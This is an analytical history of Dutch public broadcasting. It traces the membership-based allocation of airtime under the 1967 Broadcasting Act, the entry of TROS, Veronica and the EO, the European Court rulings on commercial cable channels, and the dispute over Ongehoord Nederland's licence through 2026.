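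The broadcasting associations stayed separate but changed, the VPRO most of all. Its liberal Protestant leaders wanted to reach the young and in 1967 gave airtime to *Hoepla*, an absurdist programme that showed a naked model and led to questions in parliament. They cancelled the fourth episode in January 1968, which caused a crisis on the board. Later that year the VPRO's members voted to cut its ties with the church. About sixty journalists covering the meeting were also members and voted in favour. The association dropped the full stops from its initials, which were no longer an abbreviation, and kept its airtime. The KRO's staff won seats on its board in the early 1970s, and the VARA argued for years over what it still meant to be a socialist broadcaster.

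The Museum of Broadcast Communications notes that broadcasting took much longer to adapt than the rest of Dutch society. This was most likely because a decree allotted the associations their hours without regard to size, and the licence fee did not depend on membership either. Parties, by contrast, had to win their seats again at every election, and unions lost income when members left.

By the mid-1970s the VPRO was claiming that more churchgoing Catholics belonged to the TROS, a new broadcaster known for light entertainment, than to the KRO. Piët quotes the claim without testing it, and the VPRO was then campaigning for a different broadcasting system. But if the claim was even roughly right, the KRO was using airtime meant for Catholics even though many of them had chosen to support another broadcaster.

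## The Broadcasting Act of 1967, TROS and Veronica

The associations were protected from newcomers until December 1965. A radio ship and a television platform in the North Sea, neither with a Dutch licence, had shown how much demand the associations left unmet. One cabinet fell over how to respond, and the next replaced the equal shares of airtime set in 1930 with a formula based on membership. The new rules admitted broadcasters that no pillar had founded, and the old associations soon began to imitate them.

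### Broadcasting from the North Sea

Radio Veronica made its first broadcast on 25 April 1960 from a ship under the Panamanian flag. It played pop music and was funded entirely by advertising, which was not allowed in Dutch broadcasting. In 1964 another company, the Reclame Exploitatie Maatschappij (REM, "advertising exploitation company"), built a platform on the seabed off the Dutch coast. According to offshoreradio.info's *REM-eiland*, the platform cost nine million guilders and broadcast as Radio Noordzee and TV Noordzee from mid-August to mid-December 1964.

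Critics asked who could stop political propaganda or personal attacks from a station outside Dutch law. Others did not much like commercial television but hoped the platform would force the associations to give up some of their privileges.

The government responded with the *Wet installaties Noordzee* (Staatsblad, 1964), a law on installations on the bed of the Dutch part of the North Sea, which Queen Juliana signed on 3 December. Two weeks later the authorities occupied the platform. Offshoreradio.info's *42 jaar bleef het REM platform op zee bestaan* (2023) recalls the London *Evening Standard*'s headline, "Cops put stop to pirate pops", and a Dutch paper's report that the REM's fortress had fallen. The law did not stop Veronica, probably because its ship did not stand on the seabed. Hemels dates the end of Dutch offshore radio to 31 August 1974, almost ten years later.

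### The cabinet crisis of 1965

The cabinet of Prime Minister Marijnen resigned on 26 February 1965, ten weeks after the raid. The coalition consisted of the three religious parties and the liberal People's Party for Freedom and Democracy (VVD), which had supported TV Noordzee. Van der Heiden and Brand write in *De entree van de sterke mannen* that the ministers failed to agree on the future of the associations and on advertising. Marijnen told parliament only that they disagreed about broadcasting. In a televised debate on 1 March, the Labour leader Vondeling demanded an explanation. Marijnen sat through it in silence, leaving the Speaker to announce that he would not talk.

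The queen asked Schmelzer, the KVP's parliamentary leader, to look for a compromise. The VVD wanted to drop membership as the "only saving" criterion for airtime, a phrase the Dutch normally used for the Catholic Church. It also wanted newcomers to have eighteen hours of airtime, compared with seven and a half for each large association, along with their own channel and looser ties to the umbrella bodies for radio and television. The KVP rejected the eighteen hours and the separate channel, and the ARP rejected the looser ties too.

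Talks on 11 March ran into the early hours and failed. Schmelzer reported that the parties were largely willing to settle how to divide the advertising money and work together on television. They could not agree on the conditions for admitting newcomers or on how to divide airtime. The KVP and the ARP also refused to put broadcasting "in the icebox", as earlier coalition partners had done with New Guinea.

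Historians disagree about whether the cabinet could have survived. F.J.F.M. Duynstee argued that Schmelzer had failed over points the ministers had already settled. Van der Heiden and Brand reject this, because the ministers were still divided over admission and airtime. They also explain that the politicians avoided an election because the religious parties and Labour expected broadcasting to dominate the campaign at a time when commercial television was gaining support and most Dutch people favoured TV Noordzee. Voters therefore had no direct say in the outcome.

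The KVP and the ARP formed a new coalition with Labour, without the VVD. The parties reached an agreement on broadcasting on 30 March 1965, and interim rules that opened the system to newcomers took effect on 1 December. The Broadcasting Act is dated 1 March 1967 and came into force on 29 May 1969. Each of the three governing parties was close to one of the large associations, the KRO, the NCRV or the VARA. The VVD complained that the other parties had mouthpieces inside the system while it had none.

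### Who could apply

The bill sent to the Dutch Senate, the Eerste Kamer's *Nader gewijzigd ontwerp van wet tot regeling van de omroep (Omroepwet)*, gives the Act's rules, since the Senate can accept or reject a bill but cannot amend it. An association had to be a legal entity whose main purpose was broadcasting, and it could not seek profit beyond what it needed for that purpose. It also had to offer a full programme, with culture, information, education and entertainment "in reasonable proportion". Its broadcasts had to meet cultural, religious or spiritual needs existing among the people.

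The VVD had wanted to abolish the membership criterion, but the Act made it decisive. An association needed at least 100,000 paying members who held a radio or television licence. The minimum contribution was five guilders a year, or thirteen if it included a programme guide. A smaller group could start as an aspirant broadcaster with at least 15,000 members. It then received three hours of radio a week, one hour of television a week, or both, for at most two years. If it failed to reach 100,000 members, it lost its airtime.

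The Act also limited the state's power over programmes. Associations decided the form and content of their broadcasts, and the government, unlike the control commission of the 1930s, could normally intervene only after a broadcast.

### The umbrella body's share

The Nederlandse Omroep Stichting (NOS, Dutch Broadcasting Foundation) replaced the separate umbrella bodies for radio and television. It received at least 15% of radio time and 25% of television time, and at most 40% of each. Its joint programmes had to be "meeting points" for the currents in Dutch society, including those with no broadcaster of their own. Churches, humanist societies, political parties and other small users could together receive no more than 10%.

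The associations appointed half of the NOS board, cultural and social organizations a quarter, and the Crown a quarter. Each association chose the same number of board members. Hemels counts fourteen seats for seven associations in 1975, so the VPRO, with 144,000 members, had two seats, as did the AVRO, with 827,000. The equality of 1930 thus continued on the NOS board after the Act had ended it for airtime.

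Dommering writes that the associations had a majority on this board and used it to keep the NOS from becoming a national institution like the BBC. The Act gave them only half the seats, though they may have been better organized than the other members. The associations accused the NOS of competing with them from a privileged position and opposed its plan for a current affairs programme after the evening news.

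### The formula

The minister first set aside hours for the NOS, aspirant broadcasters, advertising and small users. The associations then divided the rest by size. An association with at least 400,000 members had A status, one with at least 250,000 had B status, and one with at least 100,000 had C status. A, B and C associations received airtime in a ratio of 5 to 3 to 1.

An association with A status received five units of airtime, one with B status three and one with C status one. If *T* hours were divided among *a* associations with A status, *b* with B status and *c* with C status, one unit was *T* / (5*a* + 3*b* + *c*) hours. A C association was guaranteed at least two and a half hours a week, and any extra time it needed to reach this minimum did not reduce the others' shares.

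The Christian Science Monitor's *How Dutch TV time is allocated* gives the weekly television hours for 1983. A associations had 9 hours 6 minutes, B associations 5 hours 30 minutes, and C associations the minimum of 2 hours 30 minutes. The A and B figures fit the 5:3:1 ratio, since three-fifths of 9 hours 6 minutes is about 5 hours 28 minutes. One-fifth is only 1 hour 49 minutes, so the minimum gave each C association about 40 minutes more than the ratio would have.

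### Just below a threshold

Airtime rose in steps with membership, so a few members could move an association up or down a step. The following table applies the Act's original thresholds to the broadcasting hours of 1983.

| Members | Status | Television per week | Minutes per 1,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | C | 2 h 30 min | 1.50 |
| 249,999 | C | 2 h 30 min | 0.60 |
| 250,000 | B | 5 h 30 min | 1.32 |
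| 399,999 | B | 5 h 30 min | 0.83 |
| 400,000 | A | 9 h 06 min | 1.37 |
| 800,000 | A | 9 h 06 min | 0.68 |

Associations just below a membership threshold had the strongest reason to recruit, while the largest had the weakest. An association with 399,999 members gained 3 hours 36 minutes of television time a week, an increase of 65%, by recruiting one more person. One with 249,999 members more than doubled its time the same way. An association with 450,000 members gained no extra time by recruiting another 100,000.

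Under the Act, an association that dropped below its threshold kept its status for a year, and nothing changed if it recovered within that time. The minister could also depart from the formula when it produced a disproportionate result.

The 400,000-member threshold for A status divided the large associations. Hemels's membership figures for 1965 are 567,000 for the KRO, 485,000 for the VARA, 465,000 for the NCRV and 385,000 for the AVRO. On these figures, the AVRO would have received only three-fifths of the others' airtime. It is unclear whether the coalition chose the threshold with this in mind, but the three associations that qualified for A status were the ones close to the governing parties.

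### How TROS won its airtime

The people behind the REM founded the Televisie Radio Omroep Stichting (TROS) on 4 November 1964, while TV Noordzee was still broadcasting. TROS belonged to no church, party or union, and wanted to offer as much entertainment as possible. It could not operate as an advertising business under the new rules, so it became a non-profit foundation and looked for members.

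TROS had 60,000 members in March 1966. It received a licence under the interim rules that May and began broadcasting as an aspirant on 1 October. It gained C status a year later, B status on 1 October 1971 and A status on 1 October 1974. It had 255,000 members in 1970, 393,000 in 1973 (7,000 short of the number required for A status) and 600,000 in 1975.

TROS's promotion from B to A status in 1974 reduced the other associations' share of airtime. An A association received five units of airtime, a B association three and a C association one. Before the promotion, four A associations, one B association and two C associations shared 25 units, so each A association had 20% and TROS had 12%. Afterwards there were 27 units, and TROS and the four older A associations each had 18.5%. The shares of the KRO, the NCRV and the VARA fell even though their membership had grown or stayed roughly level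 that year.

The other early newcomer was the Evangelische Omroep (EO, Evangelical Broadcaster). Conservative Protestants founded it because they considered the NCRV too progressive. It started as an aspirant in April 1970 and gained C status in October 1972. The old pillar therefore lost its exclusive claim to speak for orthodox Protestants on the air.

Most groups that applied to become aspirant broadcasters failed, some twenty of them between 1966 and 1975. One conservative Catholic group had wanted its own station since 1971 but had only about 8,000 members. In January 1974 the government raised the threshold for aspirant broadcasters from 15,000 to 40,000 members to keep airtime from becoming too fragmented. The EO had about 30,000 members in its early days and could not have started under the new threshold.

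### Members through the programme guide

Anyone who subscribed to an association's weekly guide counted as a paying member unless they expressly refused membership. Subscribers did not have to share the association's outlook, attend meetings or even watch its programmes.

The Act also protected the guides from competition. It treated copying programme listings without permission as a breach of copyright, and the NOS could supply complete listings only to the associations and the aspirants. A household that wanted the whole week's programmes in one magazine therefore had to subscribe to an association's guide. The state then counted these subscribers as evidence of support for the association.

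The AVRO gained most from this arrangement. In 1967 it merged with Radio en Televisie Nederland, a foundation that had no airtime but published *Televizier*, a popular programme and family magazine. AVRO membership rose from 385,000 in 1965 to 807,000 in 1970, and Hemels attributes this growth more to the merger than to recruitment. The AVRO then asked for "super-broadcaster" status, which the Act did not provide for.

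The AVRO received no extra television time, but an acquired magazine had in effect earned it a sixth unit of radio time. On 1 January 1975 it had 66 hours 36 minutes of radio a week, against 55 hours 30 minutes for each of the other A associations and 11 hours 6 minutes for the VPRO and the EO. These figures correspond to exactly six, five and one units.

Total membership of the broadcasting associations, including TROS, grew from about 2.1 million in 1965–1966 to 3.2 million in 1975. The AVRO, TROS and the EO accounted for the whole increase. The combined membership of the pillars' own associations, the KRO, the NCRV, the VARA and the VPRO, fell by only about 10,000, but their share of the total shrank.

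### Vertrossing

In the 1970s the Dutch began to use the word *vertrossing*, roughly "TROS-ification", for a shift towards light, undemanding television. Valster (2020), a master's thesis on the term, argues that TROS broadcast a lot of new entertainment and that the other associations followed because they feared becoming less popular.

The economist Jan Pen, in *Dat stomme economenvolk met zijn heilige koeien*, had no objection to mindless amusement as long as it did not bother people who preferred something better, but he thought it did. TROS was growing at the expense of other associations, perhaps especially the VPRO, and they tended to make TROS-like programmes to attract members.

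The membership figures support only part of Pen's complaint. Between 1970 and 1975, TROS more than doubled its membership, but the VPRO also grew, from 112,000 to 144,000 members, and the KRO, the NCRV and the VARA each gained more than 20,000. TROS took airtime from these broadcasters but, on balance, no members. The formula still gave them reason to worry about losing members. The NCRV, which had 459,000 in 1970, would have dropped to B status if it had lost 60,000.

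Advertising may also have pushed programmes in this direction. The Act gave a separate foundation, the STER, the sole right to broadcast commercials, and the first one appeared on television on 2 January 1967. Dommering thinks advertising income led the associations to programme like commercial broadcasters, which sell large audiences to advertisers. But the minister reimbursed each association's approved costs, so an association did not directly earn more when its programmes drew more viewers. It did gain airtime when it moved up a class. The membership formula was probably the stronger incentive for a single association, while advertising made large audiences valuable to the system as a whole.

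Hemels thought people too easily treated the membership criterion as the only or main cause of the competition for audiences. Once the pillars had weakened, a broadcaster that was no longer sure what its Catholic or socialist identity required could more easily fill an evening with a quiz.

Melching calls the Act a Pyrrhic victory. The parties that wanted to protect the associations had kept commercial television out but had admitted TROS and then Veronica, two broadcasters he regards as fatal to a fragile system. He notes that *vertrossing* (from TROS) and *vervoosing* (from the initials of Veronica's association) became synonyms for the decline of the pillars.

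### Veronica comes ashore

The public broadcasters had already tried to compete with Radio Veronica by copying it. In October 1965 they opened a third radio station, Hilversum III, for pop music. A Council of Europe treaty against offshore broadcasting eventually forced Veronica to stop broadcasting from sea, and its supporters founded an association under the Act, the Veronica Omroep Organisatie (VOO).

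Veronica had advantages that most applicants lacked. According to Dommering, it had produced a generation of disc jockeys, had wide support among young pop listeners, and benefited from its image as a popular station that the police had taken away from the public. Its slogan, "You are young and you want something!", appealed to an age group and a taste rather than to a religion or a class.

Veronica was not yet among the licensed broadcasters in January 1975, but it later received public money and, according to Dommering, the same amount of airtime as the others. The advertising station had become a non-profit association that had to offer culture and education as well as music. The government had closed Veronica's offshore station but later let it broadcast from land, which was a milder way of dealing with a popular rival than suppressing it entirely.

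### The yardstick

Dommering argues that the membership yardstick became "entirely fictitious" because members were "subscribers to programme guides and nothing more". On this view, external pluralism loses its justification if nobody can tell whom each broadcaster speaks for. He thinks this explains the trouble public broadcasting ran into from the 1980s.

A 1974 trial vote, in which people chose among the associations, provides a test of this claim. In 1972 a commission under the Labour politician J. Nagel had proposed national broadcasting elections every four years. An association would need more than 12% of the vote for A status, 8% to 12% for B and 4% to 8% for C. The table compares the trial vote with the membership shares Hemels gives, and applies Nagel's thresholds to the vote.

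| Association | Share of members | Trial vote, 1974 | Status, January 1975 | Status under Nagel's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TROS | 15.8% | 25.3% | A | A |
| VARA | 15.7% | 18.1% | A | A |
| AVRO | 26.9% | 14.8% | A | A |
| NCRV | 15.3% | 14.8% | A | A |
| KRO | 17.0% | 12.6% | A | A |
| VPRO | 4.5% | 11.2% | C | B |
| EO | 4.8% | 3.3% | C | none |

The vote supports Dommering on the AVRO, which had by far the largest membership but came joint third. Its *Televizier* subscribers evidently included many people who preferred another broadcaster. Membership understated support for TROS and the VPRO, however. TROS was the most popular association, so cheap guides alone cannot explain its rise.

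But the five largest associations would have had A status on either measure. The wide classes hid most errors in the membership figures, and the AVRO's surplus of subscribers brought it no extra television time. The small associations would have been affected more, with the VPRO receiving three units instead of one and the EO losing its airtime altogether. An election gives every voter the same weight, including those who hardly care which broadcaster they choose. Membership at least required people to pay something, which favoured a small group with committed supporters.

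The main reply to Dommering's criticism is his own observation that the system's openness allowed it to absorb new trends in society, such as the pop generation. Under the 1930 rules, TROS, Veronica and the EO could not have entered however much public support they had, so even a flawed count of supporters was an improvement for them.

He adds that the system absorbed its opponents along with the new trends, since TROS and Veronica wanted the kind of entertainment that American commercial stations had long provided. This objection is fair if airtime is divided to represent different convictions, but weaker if it is divided to give groups of citizens what they want, because many of them evidently wanted entertainment. The Act left the purpose unsettled. It required associations to meet cultural, religious or spiritual needs, but measured their success by their number of subscriptions.

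Harry van Doorn, the minister responsible for broadcasting, rejected broadcasting elections, and Hemels thought Van Doorn had good reasons. Van Doorn had chaired the KRO from 1961 to 1973. In the trial vote, the KRO's share of the votes was more than four percentage points below its share of the members, and only 0.6 points above the threshold for A status.

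## Commercial television and European law, 1988–1992

The Broadcasting Act of 1967 divided airtime among the associations, which was valuable because broadcasters had no other lawful way to reach Dutch viewers. *A Coherent Media Policy* (1982), a report by the WRR, the government's advisory council, still describes the diversity of the associations as matching that of Dutch society, but by then most households had a second way to receive television.

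### Cable and satellite

According to Dommering, cable spread earlier in the Netherlands than in other countries, and nearly 80% of Dutch households were connected to a local network at the beginning of the 1980s. Municipalities owned almost all of these networks. The first ones could carry six to twelve channels, while the Dutch public broadcasters filled only two. The operators used the spare channels mainly for public television from Britain, Belgium and Germany. These foreign channels did the broadcasting associations little harm, since they carried no advertising aimed at the Dutch and, apart from Flemish television, were in foreign languages.

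Satellites let commercial companies abroad send their channels directly to the cable networks, which could then pass them on to every connected home. In July 1984 the minister responded with a regulation for these channels, which included Sky and TV 5. A cable network could pass them on only if they had no advertising aimed specifically at the Dutch public and, unless the minister gave permission, no Dutch subtitles. According to the explanatory note, the aim was to stop commercial television from coming in indirectly and competing unfairly with national broadcasting.

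### The advertisers' case of 1988

The Dutch advertisers' association, fourteen advertising agencies and a cable operator challenged the regulation in The Hague. They complained that the STER, the Dutch advertising foundation, could not show their commercials often enough, and they wanted to buy time on foreign channels. The president of the district court suspended the ban on subtitles but not the ban on advertising. Both sides appealed, and the appeal court referred nine questions to the European Court of Justice, which interpreted the treaties of the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union. Article 59 of the Community's founding treaty prohibited restrictions on services supplied from one member state to customers in another.

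In *Bond van Adverteerders* (1988), case 352/85, the European Court of Justice identified two cross-border services that the Dutch cable regulation restricted. Dutch cable operators carried programmes for foreign broadcasters, and those broadcasters showed commercials for Dutch advertisers.

The Dutch government argued that it treated foreign broadcasters no worse than the associations, which could not sell advertising. The judges instead compared Dutch television as a whole with foreign television. Dutch channels carried commercials for the Dutch public through the STER, which helped to fund the associations, but foreign channels could not carry any. The judges therefore found the regulation discriminatory. The treaty allowed discriminatory rules only under an express exception, and the only one available was for public policy.

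The government invoked pluralism, arguing that the associations could be truly diverse only if they were non-commercial, and that the STER's income allowed them to remain so. The Court replied that an economic aim, such as securing all the advertising revenue for a national foundation, could not count as public policy. Even if the aim was pluralism, the measure had to be proportionate, and the government had admitted that milder measures would work. It could, for example, have let foreign channels choose between accepting the advertising limits that applied to Dutch channels and leaving out commercials aimed at the Dutch public.

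The figures in the case also weaken the government's argument. About 70% of the associations' money came from the licence fee and about 30% from the STER, so they would have kept more than two-thirds of their income even if foreign channels had taken every commercial, as long as the government did not cut the fee.

### What the Media Act kept

Parliament had meanwhile replaced the Broadcasting Act with the Media Act, which dates from April 1987 and was in force by early January 1988. The new act kept the main features of the system. Airtime went to associations of listeners or viewers, each of which had to represent a social, cultural, religious or spiritual current named in its statutes. The associations were classed by size and funded mostly by grants from the licence fee and advertising. A new regulator, the Media Authority (Commissariaat voor de Media), took over allotting airtime.

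The *Mediabesluit* (Staatsblad, 1987), the decree that worked out the details, made some of the old rules stricter. An accountant had to certify how many members had paid, and the Media Authority could investigate the count. The decree also replaced the "reasonable proportion" of 1967 with minimum shares of each association's television time: 20% for culture, 25% for information, 5% for education and 25% for entertainment.

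These quotas limited entertainment less than they seemed to, because an informative programme about the arts could count towards both information and culture. An association that met its whole cultural quota with such programmes needed only 30% of its hours for information and education, and could fill the other 70% with entertainment. The decree also provided for a third television channel from 4 April 1988, which gave the government more airtime to divide just before the arrival of a commercial competitor that did not need any of it.

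### Two channels from Luxembourg

In 1989 the Luxembourg broadcasting company CLT, working with Dutch producers, launched RTL-Véronique, a channel aimed solely at the Dutch public and carried to the Netherlands by satellite and cable. The public broadcasters argued that it was a "U-turn operation" by Dutch producers, who were using Luxembourg to get around the ban on commercial television.

The Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court, disagreed. Dommering explains that the Council looked at which country had jurisdiction over the programme when it became available to the public. The channel operated under the licence of CLT, which already broadcast in Germany, France and Belgium and had to answer to the Luxembourg authorities for the content. The Council therefore considered the channel a genuine cross-border service.

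Another channel, TV10, tried the same route that year and failed. It belonged to the Dutch producer Joop van den Ende, according to *Dutch Ban on Private Commercial Channel Upheld* (van Loon, 1995). TV10 had a Luxembourg company and satellite broadcasting permit, but on 28 September 1989 the Media Authority decided that it had settled there only to escape Dutch law, and closed the Dutch cable networks to it. Its daily management was largely Dutch, its advertisements came from the Netherlands, and it had contracts with cable operators only in Luxembourg and the Netherlands. TV10 then decided not to broadcast.

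In *TV10 SA v Commissariaat voor de Media* (1994), the European Court of Justice upheld the regulator's approach. It ruled that a member state could treat a broadcaster as domestic if the broadcaster had moved abroad to avoid rules that protected pluralism and aimed its programmes wholly or mainly at that state.

Viewers would have noticed little difference between the two channels, since both had Dutch producers and a Dutch audience. Legally, however, RTL-Véronique worked under the licence of an established foreign broadcaster, while TV10 had set up its own new company. The rule against evasion therefore stopped Dutch producers who went to Luxembourg alone, but not those who found a partner there.

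Stations that stayed in the Netherlands had even less protection. Cable One, a radio station with light music and Dutch disc jockeys, recorded its programme in Hilversum and sent it by satellite from a Dutch ground station to the cable networks. According to a case report on the legal database Lexploria, the public broadcasters' programme foundation took the station to court in April 1988.

### The judgments of July 1991

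After losing the advertisers' case, the government still had Article 66 of the Media Act, which let cable networks carry foreign commercials aimed at the Dutch public only if they met certain conditions. A separate legal entity had to produce the commercials, and they had to be recognizable as advertising, take up no more than 5% of airtime and stay off the air on Sundays. The broadcaster had to spend all the revenue on programmes and could not help a third party make a profit. The law presumed that any commercial shown with a Dutch-language or subtitled programme was aimed at the Dutch public.

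A commercial broadcaster could hardly meet the last two conditions, because its owners expected a profit. Article 66 in effect gave foreign companies access to Dutch advertisers only if they became something like a Dutch association.

On 6 January 1988 the Media Authority fined ten cable operators for carrying foreign channels that did not comply. The operators appealed, and the Council of State referred the matter to the European Court of Justice, which decided *Stichting Collectieve Antennevoorziening Gouda and others v Commissariaat voor de Media* (case C-288/89) on 25 July 1991.

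This time the Council of State had found that the rule did not discriminate, so the government could rely on a wider range of justifications than in 1988. The Court accepted pluralism as one of them, holding that a policy to protect the freedom of expression of the country's social, cultural, religious and philosophical groups could justify restricting services. It linked this aim to the right to free expression in the European Convention on Human Rights.

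The Court nevertheless rejected the conditions because it saw no necessary connection between Dutch pluralism and the way a foreign company was organized. The Netherlands could promote pluralism through suitable rules for its own broadcasters. Limits on the length or timing of commercials could be lawful if they were meant to protect consumers or the quality of programmes. But Article 66 imposed them only on advertising aimed at the Dutch public, the market in which foreign channels competed with the STER. The judges concluded that the rules protected the STER's income, as the 1984 regulation had.

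On the same day, the European Court of Justice decided *Commission of the European Communities v Kingdom of the Netherlands* (1991), case C-353/89. It rejected the advertising conditions on the same grounds. It also considered the Media Act's requirement that the associations spend their whole radio production budget, and 75% of their television budget, with a Dutch company that supplied studios, set workshops and technicians.

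The government argued that this company kept the system pluralistic by giving every association access to good facilities, and that it also looked after archives, an orchestra and choirs. It feared that the company would collapse without guaranteed customers and that many people would lose their jobs. The Court replied that hiring a foreign studio could not affect pluralism. If the Dutch company served the associations well, nobody needed to force them to use it, and the state already paid for its cultural work separately. The government had begun to abolish the duty to use the company, for television from January 1991 and for radio from January 1992.

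The reasoning about the studios is hard to fault, since a Catholic programme made with Belgian technicians is still a Catholic programme. The reasoning about foreign channels is more open to question. The Court considered whether the associations could remain diverse under Dutch rules, which they could, but not how many people would still watch them once viewers had commercial channels in their own language.

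### Veronica's help for a competitor

RTL-Véronique owed part of its name to Veronica, a former pirate station that had become a public association. Veronica's chairman and secretary had drawn up the business plan and given legal advice for the Luxembourg company, at Veronica's expense. The association had also guaranteed the channel's bank credit and agreed to finance another company's purchase of a minority stake.

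Article 57 of the Media Act barred associations with airtime from any activity besides making programmes, unless the law or the Media Authority allowed it. The Authority imposed what Dommering calls a heavy fine on Veronica, which replied that European law left it free to invest its money in another member state.

In *Vereniging Veronica Omroep Organisatie v Commissariaat voor de Media* (1993, case C-148/91), the European Court of Justice ruled against the association. It cited its 1991 rulings, which had left the Netherlands free to set rules for its own broadcasters. Article 57 was such a rule. It kept money meant for pluralistic broadcasting out of commercial ventures and stopped associations from using a foreign company to escape their obligations.

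The Dutch government's pluralism defence failed in 1988. In 1991 the Court accepted pluralism as an aim but rejected the measures the government had taken to pursue it. The defence succeeded in 1993 because the government was now using it against a broadcaster that had requested and received Dutch airtime. Together, the three judgments left the associations under stricter rules than their new competitors.

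### Audience shares

The success of the Luxembourg channel made the ban on Dutch commercial television pointless, and the government soon changed the law. The new licences let any number of Dutch commercial channels use the cable. RTL kept its Luxembourg base and added a second channel. By the mid-1990s CLT held about 47% of the company and the Dutch publisher VNU 38%, according to a European Commission decision reproduced by Lexaris.

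In 1996, Dommering estimated that the public broadcasters had kept more than half the audience over the previous five years and then fallen to about 40%. His figures are rounded, and he gives none for the years before 1989, when the public share was presumably higher. The public broadcasters seem to have lost fewer viewers to one commercial competitor than to several. Their share fell below half once viewers could choose among about seven national commercial channels in Dutch, and RTL's share fell that year too.

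The public channels still had larger audiences on average. Three of them shared 40% of the audience, or about 13% each, while the seven commercial channels would have averaged less than 9% even if nobody had watched foreign television.

Once channels were no longer scarce, money became the greater problem. In 1996 the Dutch football league sold its television rights for seven years, for more than a billion guilders, to a new station whose backers included Philips, the bank ING and the producer Endemol. The public broadcasters could not afford the price of at least 140 million guilders a year. At the higher of the two licence fees set in 1987, 158 guilders a year, it would have taken some 900,000 households to pay for football alone. Popular programmes were now scarce, and no membership formula determined who got them.

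### Broadcasters that did not need Dutch airtime

The Dutch rules on membership, programme quotas and profit were conditions for receiving airtime, so they bound only broadcasters that needed it. RTL-Véronique never asked for airtime, so Dutch law did not require it to certify a membership count or fill a cultural quota, and its owners could keep the profits. TROS and Veronica had accepted the rules because they had no other way to reach a national audience once their offshore stations had closed.

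TV10 planned to use a satellite that covered the Netherlands, but gave up as soon as it lost access to the cable networks, because too few homes could have received it otherwise. Satellite technology alone therefore did not end the Dutch authorities' control, since in 1989 they could still in practice keep a channel out by denying it cable access. The Community treaty, which the Netherlands had signed in 1957, before most of its households had a television, was the main reason they could not do this to RTL. Under the treaty, the state could not treat a broadcaster lawfully licensed in another member state as a pirate, as it could a station on a platform in the North Sea.

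A division of control therefore depends on whether the authority behind it can regulate the ways around it. The Dutch government no longer could. It kept the membership formula for the public channels while commercial channels multiplied, and by 1996 the formula governed three of about ten national Dutch-language channels. A system for sharing control over AI would face the same difficulty with models outside it.

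## Ongehoord Nederland and the plan for four broadcasting houses, 2021–2026

After commercial television arrived, a Dutch association still needed paying members to enter public broadcasting, but the number of members no longer determined how many hours it received. The far-right association Ongehoord Nederland ("Unheard Netherlands", ON) joined the system on these terms in 2022. In September 2026 the media minister, Rianne Letschert, announced that she intended to withdraw ON's licence. Three days later she published a bill that would abolish the membership requirement and close the system to newcomers.

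### The system as it stands

Eleven broadcasters work under NPO, the umbrella body. *Public broadcasters to be merged into four “houses” from 2029* (Gore-Langton, 2026) lists them as AVROTROS, BNNVARA, EO, Human, KRO-NCRV, Max, ON, PowNed, VPRO, WNL and Zwart. Some are mergers of older associations. Together, the eleven make programmes for three national television channels and five radio stations. The news broadcaster NOS and the educational broadcaster NTR also belong to the system, regardless of what happens to the others.

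The government recognizes broadcasters for five years at a time. According to the Ministry of Education, Culture and Science, at most six organizations can hold full recognition at once. An organization can be a single association or a partnership, so nine of the eleven broadcasters share the six places. The other two, ON and Omroep Zwart, have provisional licences as aspirant broadcasters. The rapper Akwasi set up Zwart to bring more diversity to television.

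Gore-Langton writes that a new group needs 50,000 paying members for a provisional licence and 100,000 to keep a permanent place. Helt (2026), in *Handreiking naar kleinere omroepen*, writes that the 100,000 rule applies to merged broadcasters such as AVROTROS, while smaller ones need 50,000 to stay. The two accounts are consistent if a small association can keep its place by joining a partnership. In 2021 the Ministerie van OCW required Human, WNL and PowNed to join one.

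Broadcasting associations used to receive a fixed number of hours based on their membership. In 1975, an association with A status knew its weekly hours in advance. In December 2021, members of parliament asked whether NPO could obstruct ON's programmes. The Ministerie van OCW replied that ON's licence gave it a right to airtime and a budget, but that the law had long since stopped guaranteeing a number of hours. ON therefore had to work with NPO to get a place in the schedule.

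The licence fee ended in 2000, and the money now comes mainly from the state budget. The Ministerie van OCW put the total for media policy in 2026 at about 1.307 billion euros, which covers more than the national broadcasters. De Dagelijkse Standaard, an opinion site hostile to public broadcasting, gives figures from the minister's letter for 2027 in *Letschert (D66) voedt NPO-put en jaagt vrije sites kapot*. The national broadcasters would receive about 939 million euros, and advertising income would fall from 165.5 to 141.4 million.

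On these figures, advertising supplied about 13% of the media budget in 2026. In the advertisers' case of 1988, the STER had provided about 30% of the associations' money. The two percentages are not exactly comparable, but they suggest that the associations now depend more on funding that a minister proposes and parliament approves.

### Entry in 2022 and the attempt to remove ON in 2023

Nine existing broadcasters and three aspiring ones (ON, Zwart and Omroep Bersama) applied for recognition before February 2021. The ministry asked the Council for Culture, the Media Authority and NPO for advice, and could refuse an applicant that seemed unwilling to cooperate. ON's provisional licence took effect on 1 January 2022.

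Ongehoord Nederland (ON) had trouble with NPO almost at once. By April 2023 NPO had sanctioned ON three times, and on 24 April it asked the ministry to withdraw ON's licence. According to the Ministerie van OCW, this was the first such request. Article 2.33 of the Media Act of 2008 allows NPO to make one if it has sanctioned a broadcaster twice or thinks the broadcaster is not cooperating enough with the others.

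NPO based its request on ON's lack of cooperation, but the request did not bind the state secretary then responsible for media, who applied a stricter test. According to the Ministerie van OCW's *Politiek en media* (2023), a broadcaster can lose its licence on this ground only if its failure to cooperate is "structural and very manifest". The state secretary thought that ON's failure did not meet this test, and announced on 27 November 2023 that the request would fail. NPO and ON replied on 11 December, but their replies did not change the outcome (Ministerie van OCW, 2023).

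The refusal counts against the idea that the government was looking for an excuse to remove ON. NPO had sanctioned ON three times and formally requested its removal, but the state secretary kept it on the air. The refusal also meant that NPO, whose other members share the channels and the budget with ON, could not expel a competitor on its own authority.

### Fines, an evaluation and a programme about Hitler

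The public broadcasters' ombudsman later reprimanded ON several times for spreading untrue information and for mixing fact with opinion. In 2025 the Media Authority criticized ON for taking no action against the presenter Raisa Blommestijn after a court convicted her of group insult and defamation.

In the autumn of 2025 the Media Authority also fined ON 40,000 euros. Nieuws.nl reports that the fine was imposed partly because the presenter Tom de Nooijer was a municipal councillor in Oldebroek, which created at least the appearance of a conflict of interest. The fine also covered breaches of ON's editorial charter.

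Such a conflict would have puzzled the founders of the system, who considered it ordinary for a Catholic or socialist politician to speak on his own association's radio broadcasts. The Media Authority now expects a broadcaster to have an outlook but to keep its journalists separate from elected politics.

In April 2026 the ministry was still planning for ON to stay. Its note of 21 April mentions an intention to seek advice on which of the new broadcasting houses ON could join (Ministerie van OCW, 2026).

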